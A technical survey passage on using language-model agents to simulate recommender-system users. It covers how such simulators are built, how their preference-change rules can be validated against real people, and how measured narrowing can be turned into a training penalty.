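Many simulators of recommender users rely on the language model for much more than Moore and colleagues do. The developer describes a person in words, shows the model a slate of recommendations and has it answer as that person would. This saves the developer from writing a formula for how preferences change, but it makes the transition rule hard to find.

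### How such a user is built

Researchers call each simulated person an agent. In RecLoop, the simulation of Amazon shoppers in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, an agent works as follows:

1. Before the simulation starts, a language model reads a real shopper's purchases, ratings and reviews and writes a first-person profile of 200 to 300 words, covering interests, shopping habits and personal values.
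2. A short-term memory holds the agent's picks from the last five cycles, with the reason the model gave for each. A long-term memory holds every pick.
3. In each cycle, the model receives a prompt with the profile, the short-term memory and descriptions of five recommended items. It returns the number of the item the shopper would choose, along with a reason.
4. Every five cycles, in a step called reflection, the model reads the whole history and summarizes the shopper's patterns and trends. The simulator uses this summary to rewrite the profile but keeps the original as an anchor.

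The profiles rest on little evidence, since the average shopper has only about nine recorded purchases in one dataset and eleven in the other. One sample profile describes a shopper as enjoying family gatherings and valuing inclusivity on the basis of a few board games. It is also unclear whether agents have to choose an item. The paper describes them as always picking one, but the prompt in its appendix also lets them pick nothing. This matters because a shopper who can refuse a bad set of recommendations gives the recommender very different feedback from one who has to take something.

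*Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) represents the choice step as a probability, P(aᵢ | M, L), where M is the person's memory, L is the slate and aᵢ is the choice of item i. These probabilities add up to 1 across the slate. RecSim uses the same kind of choice model, but its probabilities come from a formula instead of a language model.

Two systems from 2023 introduced most of this design. *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, RecAgent, whose agents search for films, browse recommendations and chat with each other. In a run of 50 agents over 50 rounds, the entropy of the recommended films fell about 8.5 percent from its highest point. Replacing one film in five with a random one raised entropy again, though more frequent replacement made the agents less satisfied. In a separate test, three people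 rated how believable the agents' chats and posts were. After 15 rounds, all the scores were below 4 out of 5, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model could no longer find the important information in a long memory. If so, most of the 50-round run took place after the agents had started to deteriorate.

A few months later, *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Agent4Rec, which had 1,000 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each agent had a profile based on 25 items from a real user's history. The agents also remembered feelings such as satisfaction and fatigue, which could make them leave. Over four rounds, with the recommender retrained after each, the number of genres in the agents' recommendations fell and the top genre's share rose.

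Two behaviors of Agent4Rec's agents matter for narrowing. First, they tended to pick a similar number of films no matter how few suited the person they simulated. When only 2 films in 20 came from the real user's history, nearly four picks in five were wrong. Such an agent would accept cooking videos from a slate that would make a real viewer close the app, and the recommender would learn to show more cooking videos. Second, the agents rarely gave low ratings, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the language model's prior knowledge of which films are bad. In the model of Aridor and colleagues, people narrow their choices because they don't know what they will enjoy, so an agent with that prior knowledge may lack this reason to narrow.

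### Where the transition rule went

In RecSim NG's interest equation, a single number, λ, sets how far each viewing moves a person's interests. In RecLoop, an agent's next choice depends on its last five picks, its rewritten profile and how the language model responds to both. A developer can read the profile at any stage, but no single number sets how strongly one purchase affects the next, so the developer cannot look up that effect, or halve it and run the simulation again.

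Some systems do use formulas for parts of the process. In RecAgent, the chance of forgetting a memory is proportional to

1 − ½(s + r) × max(r^β, δ)

where s is the memory's importance and r its recency, both between 0 and 1, and β and δ control how quickly memories fade. With β at 2, δ at 0.1 and an importance of 0.8, the formula gives 0.31 for a recent memory (r = 0.9) and 0.95 for an old one (r = 0.2). A developer can change β and see which memories survive. What the survivors do to the agent's choices still depends on the language model.

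The wording of the prompts is also part of the rule. RecLoop's choice prompt tells the model to stay consistent with the shopper's persona and previous interactions, which favours repetition, much as mere exposure does, and discourages boredom. The original profile may counteract this, like the fixed baseline in hedonic adaptation. Nobody chose or measured a rate for either effect. The reflection schedule matters too, because a run of 15 cycles allows at most three rewrites of the profile, and a rewrite after the last cycle has no effect.

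Even the kind of profile can change the result. In *SimTok*, Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 viewers of short videos using two kinds of profile. Entropy dropped sharply and then partly recovered when the profiles gave each viewer a motive for watching, but it dropped and stayed low when they gave scores for personality traits instead. One of the five possible motives was looking for variety, so the prompts may have produced some of the recovery directly. With so few viewers, chance may also have contributed.

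The rest of the rule comes from the language model itself. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, had four models act as social media users. Each model saw five short feeds, with one claim appearing in all of them, and then rated that claim and three new ones on a seven-point scale. Some runs asked for ratings of truth, and others for importance, sentiment or interest. People tend to rate repeated claims as truer, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models would too. They collected 336,000 ratings:

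| Model | Effect of repeating a claim |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | Raised ratings of truth in particular |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Raised all four ratings, as mere exposure would |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Raised truth slightly but lowered other ratings |
| GPT-5-nano | No effect on truth, and mild scepticism otherwise |

If a developer replaced Gemma with GPT-5-nano and changed nothing else, the simulated users would therefore no longer come to believe claims they hear repeatedly. The experiment covers only short feeds and single claims, so it doesn't show how these models would behave over months of shopping or viewing. But it is good evidence that changing the model also changes the transition rule.

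A developer can recover part of the rule by experiment. She could give an agent two histories that differ only by ten cooking videos, offer it the same slate many times after each history, and compare how often it picks cooking. She would have to repeat this whenever the model or the prompts changed. Some newer designs make the rule even harder to trace. In RecVerse, the simulator in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026), the agent learns how to update its own memory by training on real shopping sessions.

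### RecLoop's results

RecLoop is among the largest tests of narrowing with agents of this kind. It covers 4,905 shoppers and 2,420 items in Amazon's Office Products category, and 19,412 shoppers and 11,924 items in Toys and Games. The agents run on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each run lasts 15 cycles, and the recommender retrains on the agents' picks after every cycle.

The study compares four recommenders. SASRec and Mamba4Rec score every item against the shopper's history, while TIGER and OneRec generate recommendations as sequences of codes. The table gives the average overlap between shoppers' lists in the last cycle, and the Gini coefficient of exposure in the first and last cycles.

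| Recommender | Overlap, Office Products | Overlap, Toys and Games | Gini, Toys and Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 → 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 → 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 → 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 → 0.916 |

An overlap of 0.223 would be equivalent to every pair of shoppers sharing about 1.8 of their five items, and an overlap of 0.064 to every pair sharing about 0.6. Concentration generally rose. On Office Products, all four recommenders ended with a Gini coefficient between 0.966 and 0.993, although the lists had enough places to show every item about ten times.

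The researchers conclude that the code-based recommenders generally narrow people less. The overlap figures for Office Products support this, but those for Toys and Games are mixed, since OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four. OneRec's Gini coefficient rose least, partly because it started so high that it had little room to rise. Mamba4Rec, one of the traditional recommenders, spread its exposure most evenly at the end.

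The codes run from coarse to fine, so they also show at which level TIGER narrowed. On Office Products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27.0 percent of recommendations at the start and 86.6 percent at the end. The entropy of the first code fell by 53.6 percent, compared with only 13.4 percent for the finest code. TIGER was still recommending a variety of items, but from far fewer broad regions of the catalogue. For OneRec, entropy fell by 18.4 percent for the first code and 13.4 percent for the finest.

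Model size also mattered. On Toys and Games, the largest version of OneRec, with 3 billion parameters, was still using 129 of 256 first codes at the end, compared with 63 for the version with half a billion. The difference was smaller on Office Products.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* acknowledges that the researchers did not calibrate the agents to real interactions on the same datasets, that they ran each configuration only once, and that the agents' feedback was deterministic. The researchers advise readers to treat the results as comparisons between recommenders under the same simulated feedback, not as estimates of how much real shoppers would narrow.

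Even comparisons between recommenders need some care, because each was run only once. OneRec's overlap on Toys and Games began at about 0.048, jumped to 0.103 in the fourth cycle and ended at 0.057, so its final gap of 0.007 from SASRec means little. The two differ more than threefold on Office Products, which is harder to attribute to chance. Testing four recommenders on Toys and Games already takes nearly 1.2 million choices, but a developer could repeat the test on a sample of shoppers.

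The deterministic feedback comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's answers are. At zero, the model always gives its most probable answer. Suppose the model gives a shopper a 60 percent chance of choosing pens and a 40 percent chance of choosing notebooks. At temperature zero she always picks pens, so the recommender never learns that she also likes notebooks. This probably speeds up narrowing.

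Raising the temperature can make simulated users' choices more varied. In one of the experiments on business decisions in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models' answers clustered on a few options while people's ranged widely, and a higher temperature reduced the difference. But a higher temperature may not change how agents respond to what they have seen. Bouleimen and colleagues ran three of their models at temperatures of 0.1 and 1 and found almost the same repetition effects at both.

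### Agents that try to escape

Prompts can change an agent's behaviour so easily that researchers can also use them as the experimental treatment. Feng and colleagues compare agents prompted to be explorers with agents prompted to be passive viewers, using a ratio called Bubble Escape Potential. The agents run on Qwen2.5-14B, and the recommender retrains on their picks after each round.

The score depends on how forcefully the prompts are worded, so it means little without them. Milder versions of both prompts lowered it from 1.35 to 1.20 under a random recommender and from 1.24 to 1.05 under TiCoSeRec. The random recommender still scored higher, so the measure may still be useful for ranking the two under fixed prompts.

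In one comparison, the prompt mattered more than the recommender. Variety fell more slowly when the researchers kept the recommender LightGCN and prompted the agents to be explorers than when they kept ordinary agents and replaced LightGCN with TiCoSeRec. It is also unclear which prompt is closer to a real viewer, because explorers and passive viewers behave in opposite ways but both matched real viewing records with 68 percent accuracy.

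In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) test agents on real platforms. They recorded two people watching a total of 1,719 short videos and had an automated interviewer ask them why they watched or skipped videos. They then trained a model that processes images and sound to predict each person's behaviour, mainly how long they would watch a video.

Training on recorded behaviour improved accuracy far more than the written profile did. For one of the two people, the model's relative error in viewing time was 0.617 with both, 0.633 without the profile, and 1.161 without the training. For the other person, training reduced the relative error but left the average error at about 19 seconds. With only two people, it is hard to say how far this applies to other simulators, but it suggests that a vivid profile does not guarantee a realistic agent.

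The researchers gave the agents new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, and counted the categories in each stretch of 50 videos. After 800 videos, the count had fallen by 20 percent for one agent and 40 percent for the other. The agents respond only to their profile and the current video, so their tastes can't change, and the decline is only in what they were shown. The baseline is the feed of a new account, which is presumably broad because the platform knows nothing about the user yet, so some of the decline is ordinary personalization.

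To test escape, each agent watched 400 videos in character and then another 400 with its preferences reversed, lingering on videos it would have skipped and skipping those it would have watched. Zhao and colleagues also call their score Bubble Escape Potential, but calculate it as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the mixes of categories in the two sets of videos. It is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no categories in common. The two agents scored 0.34 and 0.27 on Bilibili, 0.27 and 0.24 on Kuaishou, and 0.29 and 0.11 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

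The score of 0.11 suggests that Douyin hardly responded to the second agent's change of behaviour. But the score measures how much a feed changes, not how narrow it is, and a feed can change from one narrow mix to another. Two samples of 400 videos would also differ somewhat even if the agent had behaved the same way throughout. A control run without the reversal would measure that difference.

### What to record

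A developer who uses language models as simulated users should record every setting that could affect how those users change. RecLoop's settings show what such a record might contain.

| Setting | In RecLoop | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and version | Qwen3-8B | Models respond differently to repetition |
| Prompts and starting profiles | Prompts in the appendix, with one sample profile | Wording can encourage consistency or variety |
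| Temperature | 0 | A low setting can turn a mild preference into a constant choice |
| Memory length | 5 cycles | A short memory gives recent exposure more influence |
| Reflection interval | 5 cycles | It limits how often the profile can change |
| Seeds and number of runs | One run per configuration | Without repeats, nobody can tell an effect from chance |

The exact version of the model matters because companies withdraw old ones. An earlier study of repeated claims used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which is now deprecated. An open model such as Qwen3-8B is safer because anyone can keep a copy.

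Repeating runs is already fairly common. *Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems* (2025), for example, reports averages over three runs at a temperature of 0.1. Fewer studies vary the prompts. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) reran its simulator with ten rewordings of the same prompts, keeping the agents and random seeds the same, and the simulator's performance varied moderately. A developer testing for narrowing could run the candidate policy and the baseline under each rewording, and with at least two language models, to see whether the policy is still narrower than the baseline.

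It also helps to log what each agent saw, remembered and chose. Ma and Ren (2026), in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, include such a trace among seven components that an outsider should be able to audit. The log should also include the agent's stated reasons, but these are more text from the same model and may not explain the choice. To test whether an agent picked a cooking video because of the last five videos it watched, the developer can delete those five from its memory and offer the same slate again.

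## Checking simulated change against real people

Deleting an agent's memories shows what drives the agent, but not whether a real viewer with the same history would have picked the same video. Only data from people can show that, and many simulation studies never compare their agents with people. RecLoop, for instance, did not calibrate its agents to real interactions. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recommenders that use language-model agents, lists the calibration of simulated users as an unresolved issue in the field.

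A developer can make four comparisons, and each establishes more than the one before it:

1. The next choice. The simulator gets a real person's history and slate, and the developer counts how often it picks what she picked.
2. The long history. Simulated people run without correction for months, and their histories should resemble real ones in length, variety and the differences between people.
3. The effect of a new policy. When the recommender changes, simulated behaviour should change in the same direction as real behaviour and by about the same amount.
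4. The change in the person. After the same exposure, simulated tastes or beliefs should end up where real ones do.

The third comparison may be enough for a test for narrower exposure, but a test for narrower tastes or beliefs needs the fourth, because only the fourth checks the transition rule directly.

### Two rules that fit the same log

Suppose the video service has always shown its viewer slates of ten videos, eight of them about cooking, and the log shows that she picks a cooking video 80 percent of the time. One developer writes a simulator with fixed tastes, in which the chance of a cooking pick is always 0.8. Another assumes mere exposure, so the chance starts at 0.8 and moves a tenth of the way towards the share of cooking on the slate after each one. It stays at 0.8 because that share is always 80 percent. The two simulators give every possible log the same probability, so data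 from another million viewers on the same feed would not tell them apart.

The company now considers a feed with only cooking. After ten such slates, it offers the viewer one of the old mixed slates. In the first simulator, she still picks cooking 80 percent of the time. In the second, she picks it 93 percent of the time, and the entropy of her interest has fallen from 0.72 bits to 0.37. The developer using the first simulator reports that the policy doesn't change tastes, while the developer using the second reports that it cuts their variety by about half.

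Statisticians call this an identification problem, and randomized exposure avoids it. If the company showed the all-cooking slates to a random group of viewers and then returned everyone to the old feed, a little over 100 people in each group would usually be enough to distinguish 93 percent from 80 percent.

### From single choices to years of listening

A simulator can predict individual choices well but still get a person's overall mix of genres wrong. *From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) tested 14 simple choice models against two years of real film ratings from 2,461 people. It scored each model on hits, meaning the share of months in which a simulated pick matched a film the person rated that month, and on how closely the genres in the whole simulated history matched the real ones. The model with the most hits under three of the five recommenders also came last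 on genres most often. Depending on the recommender, its genre match was the worst of the 14 for 33 to 70 percent of people.

This may be because the model's formula makes it pick about 3.4 films from each list of ten, while real people rated about two a month. The extra picks give it more chances of a hit, but they also fill the history with films the person never watched. Even with those extra chances, the model's best hit rate was only 0.042, or about one month in 24.

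The genre score also has a weakness, because the simulated and real histories begin with the same real ratings. A simulator that adds little to those ratings will score well whatever it adds. When the recommender suggested films at random, the best choice model scored 0.864 out of 1, only slightly below the 0.873 it reached with the better recommenders. A developer can avoid this problem by scoring only what simulated people choose after the simulation begins.

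*From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) checked simulated changes in music taste against five years of records from 1,262 Last.fm listeners who were 12 to 25 years old at the start. In the simulator, a genre's pull on a listener is the sum of t^(−d) over the listener's past encounters with it, where t is the number of hours since each encounter. The setting d controls how quickly encounters lose influence as they age. An encounter 100 times as old as another counts for a quarter as much if d is 0.3, and a fortieth as much if d is 0.8.

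The researchers tried six values of d on six months of data. These values describe quite different people, yet with one recommender the average similarity between simulated and real genres ranged only from 0.607 to 0.624. Each value was the best fit for at least a tenth of the listeners. The researchers then gave each listener their best-fitting value and simulated four more years. They did not run the six settings separately over that period, so the study doesn't show how far the results would have diverged.

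The fitted simulation became less like the real listeners over time. For those who were 13 at the start, the similarity between simulated and real listening fell from 0.684 in the first month to 0.578 after a year and 0.497 by the age of 17. Alternative music's share of the new artists these listeners played fell from 17.1 to 12.9 percent, while in the simulation it rose slightly, from 21.1 to 21.6 percent. The number of new artists the real listeners explored in four weeks fell from 13.9 to 7.8 within a year, while the simulated number stayed at almost 19.

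The match between simulated and real listening declined at about the same rate at every age, although the researchers had expected the simulation to fail mainly for children, whose tastes are still developing. Children's real tastes did move away from their starting point faster than young adults' did, and the simulation did not reproduce this. Part of the mismatch between simulated and real listening may come from the set-up, since simulated listeners could choose only from the recommender's list, while real listeners could find music anywhere.

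The direction of the error matters in a test of narrowing. These simulated teenagers keep their early tastes, so a developer who used them would not expect a 17-year-old to have moved on from alternative music, and would not notice if a policy stopped her from doing so.

### Trait interference

A simulated user's history can have a realistic length for the wrong reason. Agent4Rec and SimUSER give each simulated user an activity level, which should determine how long she browses but not what she likes. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two stay separate. They raised only the activity level of low-activity users and showed them the same lists of 20 films, four to a page, with the best matches first. The average number of pages that Agent4Rec's users viewed rose from 1.0 to 3.1, and their satisfaction score rose from 3.18 to 7.44.

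The researchers then made the lists worse, with nine poor matches for every good one. High-activity users still rated these lists 6.51 on average, about twice as high as low-activity users had rated the much better ones. They also picked films that were further from their profiles. Kim and colleagues call this trait interference, meaning that the instruction to keep browsing overrides the instruction about taste.

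Real people show the opposite pattern to the simulated users. Those who rated more items gave lower ratings on average, with a rank correlation of −0.37 for MovieLens films and −0.07 for Amazon CDs. Kim and colleagues infer that active users are stricter. These users may also have run out of favourites, since anyone who rates a thousand films will include some mediocre ones.

An active simulated viewer would keep clicking on a feed that had stopped suiting her, and the recommender would train on those clicks as if she liked the videos. Kim and colleagues address this by labelling each page as above, near or below the user's usual standard, which they calculate from her real history, and making her leave after two poor pages in a row. Developers can check for the problem without adopting this fix by comparing simulated users with real ones at each level of activity.

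### Switching the recommender

Google has tested whether simulated users respond correctly to a policy that was not in their training data. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) simulated people joining YouTube Music, which shows new users a series of artists and asks which ones they like. They used RecSim NG to train neural networks on logs from the existing policy, and estimated each person's real tastes from what that person listened to in the following weeks. They then connected the simulated users to YouTube Music's production software and ran a new policy. The table gives the change from the old policy, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

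| Test of the new policy | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | About 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the launch figures than the live experiment did, mainly because the live experiment was too small to measure effects of this size reliably. The simulation's narrower intervals reflect chance variation among simulated users, which a developer can reduce by simulating more of them. They don't account for the possibility that the user model is wrong, so they can make the results look more certain than they are.

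A further test compared three versions of another policy, each giving a different weight to covering a wide range of artists. The simulation's ranking of the versions matched the launch data for the number of artists selected, but not for the number shown. The simulation predicted that the version with the least weight on coverage would show users 0.75 percent more artists than the existing policy, but in the launch data it showed 0.29 percent fewer. All these differences were within the margin of error. Three policies can also be ordered in only six ways, so a random guess would get one ranking right a sixth of the time.

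Hsu and colleagues expect such predictions to hold when the logs contain varied behaviour and the new policy is not radically different from the old ones. Both conditions held here, and signing up takes a single session, so tastes have little time to change. The researchers worry more about good policies that a simulator underrates than about bad ones that it overrates, because an overrated policy is then tested in a live experiment, which reveals the mistake. That safeguard is weaker for narrowing, because a live experiment of a few weeks may also miss slow harm that the simulator missed.

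*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark for simulators, reports less favorable results. The team collected 64,729 sessions by 11,010 people on a large Asian shopping platform. They score simulators at five levels: whether the outputs are valid actions, whether the next action is right, whether sessions unfold realistically, whether different kinds of shopper behave differently, and whether totals such as clicks and purchases match.

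They then used a real experiment in which the platform had compared two ranking policies. Each simulator ran 5,000 simulated shoppers under each policy. The last column below is the simulated difference in clicks per item shown divided by the real difference, so a perfect simulator would get 1. Next-action accuracy comes from the single-session tests.

| Simulator | Next-action accuracy | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
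|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, without special training | – | 0.004 |
| AlignUSER | 0.250 | 0.020 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.190 | 0.162 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.311 | 0.191 |
| STA | 0.290 | 0.297 |
| OPTD, the researchers' own | 0.320 | 0.713 |
| GPT-6-Sol | – | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | – | 2.154 |

Customer-R1 and OPTD predict the next action almost equally well, but one reproduced 19 percent of the real effect and the other 71 percent. A developer who checked only next-action accuracy would have little reason to prefer either. The two general-purpose GPT-6 models exaggerated the effect. All eight models got its direction right, which may be enough to choose between two policies but not to set the size of a penalty.

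A simulator can also score poorly on individual decisions but well on totals. SimUSER chose the right next action only 17 percent of the time, yet its mix of purchases, filled carts and exits with neither was the second closest to reality in single sessions. Its individual errors had evidently cancelled out in the totals. Lifelike sessions are not good evidence that a simulator predicts a policy's effect accurately, either. Annotators who saw a real session beside one of OPTD's identified the simulated one only 38.7 percent of the time, picked the wrong one 26.3 percent of the time and were otherwise unsure, yet OPTD understated the policy effect by 29 percent.

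Zhao and colleagues tested only one pair of policies and measured clicks, not narrowing. Simulated shoppers with fixed tastes could in principle reproduce the change in clicks perfectly, because a better ranking gets more clicks even from people whose tastes haven't changed.

### Whether simulated beliefs move as people's do

Researchers have begun to make the fourth comparison for beliefs. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, from July 2026, 391 people in the UK used a five-point scale to give their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, they read three Reddit comments, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then simulated each participant, using a prompt that included the participant's starting view, familiarity with the topic,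 demographic details and personality scores.

Five of the six models showed no significant bias in either direction, but an unbiased average doesn't show how closely a model matched individual people. GPT-5-mini's average error was only 0.01 points because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Its typical error, ignoring direction, was 0.82 points, compared with 0.64 for the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash.

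The models also gave more neutral answers than people did and, in general, fewer extreme ones. Their stated views changed more often than people's, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of the comments were practically unrelated to the participants' rankings, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. This mismatch is partly excusable because participants disagreed so much about which comments were convincing that individual rankings may be close to unpredictable.

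The frequent small shifts are a more serious problem for a test of narrowing. Real people often don't shift at all. In Biswas and colleagues' study, too, two thirds of the changes participants reported were zero. If nearly every simulated user shifts a little, the population would look healthily responsive, and a developer could miss a policy that made more people immovable.

Starting views mattered most. When the six models had to guess them, all six guessed badly and then got the final views wrong too. Adding demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. The need for accurate starting views is a problem for any simulation with more than one round, because the second round starts from the simulated answers of the first. The researchers call the likely build-up of error "simulation drift". They inferred it from their results and did not measure it over several rounds.

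In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (May 2026), Proma, Druckman and colleagues had 12 openly available models stand in for 341 participants in an earlier experiment, in which people could influence one another's views on immigration and fuel. Each participant had rated a statement from 0 to 4, seen other people's ratings and reasons, had a chance to revise their rating, and then chosen whom to follow.

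The researchers measured conformity by correlating how far a person's first rating was from the average of those she saw with how far she then moved her rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55. The models also showed a weaker preference for like-minded people. People followed others whose ratings differed from their own by 0.95 points on average. Seven of the nine models that could complete this stage followed people who were further away, by as much as 1.60 points.

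These two errors distort estimates of narrowing in opposite directions. A simulator with too much conformity exaggerates how far a one-sided feed changes someone's beliefs. A simulator with too little attraction to like-minded people understates how far people narrow their own feeds. If the errors happened to cancel, the simulator would get the total narrowing right but mispredict the effect of a policy that changed only one of these tendencies, such as hiding suggestions of whom to follow.

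Models can probably do better than they did in this study. They started from their own guesses about participants' first ratings, which was enough to spoil the results in the UK study. The conformity measure also subtracts the first rating from both of the quantities it correlates, so random noise in that rating raises the correlation even if nobody influences anybody. Proma and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1.2, which adds noise.

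With simulators that store inner states as numbers, a different mistake is to treat internal consistency as agreement with real people. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracks a simulated user's mental reserves, emotional satisfaction and sense of how well the content fits her self-image. After each item, the last two move 35 percent of the way towards a target that depends on the item. Logs contain no record of such states, so the researchers run real clicks through the same formulas and compare the results with the simulator's states. They acknowledge that this measures internal consistency, not agreement with anything measured in people. Because both sets of states come from the same formulas, a simulator could pass even if its transition rule were entirely wrong.

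### Experiments to reproduce

Randomized experiments on real people provide better targets. In the experiment that used an imitation of YouTube, slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Suppose a simulator moves a viewer's attitude a tenth of the way towards each video's position. Five one-sided videos would then close 41 percent of the gap. A change that large would very likely show up in a survey of thousands of people, so the experiment counts strongly against that rate. It can't rule out a rate of one thousandth, which would close only 0.5 percent of the gap after five videos but 63 percent after a thousand, so a short experiment can leave open slow changes that matter over a year.

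The trial on X is a harder target because switching the algorithmic feed on moved political attitudes, but switching it off did not move them back. If simulated people drift towards whatever their current feed shows, the simulator will wrongly predict a reversal. To reproduce the result, it probably has to track the accounts that people began to follow under the algorithm. For chat assistants, Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is a useful target, since a single conversation brought people with opposite leanings closer together. If simulated users with opposite leanings move apart after one chat with an ordinary assistant, the simulator has not reproduced that result.

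None of these three experiments measured narrowing. The UK data come closer because they record each person's view before and after known arguments, but they cover only one short exposure per topic. The researchers have released the data for testing other simulators. A randomized trial lasting several months would provide a direct target for simulators if it ended by showing every participant the same varied slates and the same new evidence.

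### A validation procedure

A developer can work through the comparisons in order, stopping to repair the simulator whenever it fails one. At every stage, the developer should hold out some of the people, dates or policies from the fitting. The simulator should also outperform a trivial baseline, such as a program that always picks the viewer's favourite topic or one whose preferences never change.

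| Stage | What to compare | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Next choice | Picks by people whose data played no part in the fitting | The simulator does no better than the trivial rival, or does well only for typical users |
| Long history | New choices only, month by month, for separate groups of users | Simulated tastes stand still while real ones move, or very active users accept anything |
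| New policy | Real and simulated effects for several pairs of policies | The direction is right but the size is several times too large or too small, or the policies come out in the wrong order |
| Changed tastes or beliefs | People before and after randomized exposure, using the same slates or evidence for everyone | Nearly everyone shifts a little, tastes recover when real ones don't, or an effect appears where the experiment found none |

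The developer should write down the simulator's predictions for the last two stages before looking at the real results. Otherwise they could easily keep adjusting a prompt or a rate until the simulator produces the known answer. If the simulator passes the first three stages and no data exist for the fourth, the developer can use it to predict exposure and clicks, but its transition rule is still an assumption. A pass also applies only to policies like those tested. If the developer trains a new policy against the simulator, they should check the simulator again, because training may exploit errors that the earlier policies never triggered.

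## Turning measured narrowing into a training penalty

A developer who finds that a policy narrows simulated people can reject it or train a new one that loses reward whenever it narrows them. Carroll and colleagues made the first full attempt at something similar in 2022, when they penalized shifts in people's preferences.

### Penalizing shifts in preferences

The method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on logged slates and choices to predict each person's next choice. The network first estimates her current preferences, and an assumed choice model converts the estimate into a probability for each item. To predict choices well, the network has to learn how preferences change.
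2. Simulate an untried policy, with the network's predictions standing in for people's choices.
3. Estimate what the same person's preferences would have been under a safer policy. A second network works backwards from her later choices to her initial preferences, and a third predicts how those would have developed.
4. Train the new policy by reinforcement learning on the simulated people, with a penalty for the difference.

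Carroll and colleagues call a change in preferences a "safe shift" if they are willing to trust it without being sure that it is good. They use two: staying at the initial preferences, and changing as one would under a random recommender. To measure how far a policy departs from a safe shift, they take the items the person picked and value them twice:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]

Here xₜ is a list of numbers describing the item she picks at step t, uₜ is the list of her preferences at that step under the policy, and sₜ is the list of preferences she would have had under the safe shift. Multiplying xₜ by either preference list, number by number, and adding the results gives her engagement with the item under those preferences. E is the average over simulated runs. If she values a cooking video at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.5 after a random feed, that step adds 0.4 to the distance.

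The policy then maximizes

Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ + a(xₜ · u₀) + b(xₜ · nₜ)]

where u₀ is her initial preferences and nₜ is her preferences under a random recommender. The experiments set a and b to 1. Apart from scale, this is the same as taking engagement and subtracting a third of each distance. The policy does best with items that she likes now, would have liked at the start, and would have liked after a random feed.

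#### Results on simulated "true" users

The distances depend on preferences, which nobody can observe in real people, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated people. Each person's preference is an angle on a circle. Everybody starts near 130°, and preferences drift towards whatever people expect their feed to satisfy. They built in two attractors, at 80° and 270°, where people choose less randomly and so give the recommender more engagement. Under a random recommender, most people drifted to one attractor, whereas reinforcement learning without a penalty drove them to the other.

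The table shows totals per person. "True rules" means that the policy trained on the people themselves, and "learned simulator" means that it trained on the networks' imitation of them.

| Measure | True rules, no penalty | True rules, penalty | Learned simulator, no penalty | Learned simulator, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Same items, valued by initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
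| Same items, valued by random-feed preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |
| Combined score | 6.33 | 16.05 | 3.36 | 15.52 |
| Combined score as the networks estimated it | 8.91 | 14.87 | 7.17 | 15.15 |

The penalty clearly changed what the policy did. Without it, people ended up picking items that they would have given a negative value at the start. With the true rules, the penalty reduced engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but few companies would agree. The rise in the combined score is less impressive than it looks because only the penalized policies were trained to maximize that score. The more useful result is that training in the learned simulator worked almost as well as training on the true rules.

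In the last row, though, the networks rated the unpenalized policy trained in the learned simulator at 7.17, more than twice its true score of 3.36. Most of the error came from the random-feed baseline, which they estimated at 1.48 when it was −1.83. They still rated both penalized policies well above both unpenalized ones, but they ranked the two penalized policies in the wrong order and were least accurate about a policy that badly needed correcting.

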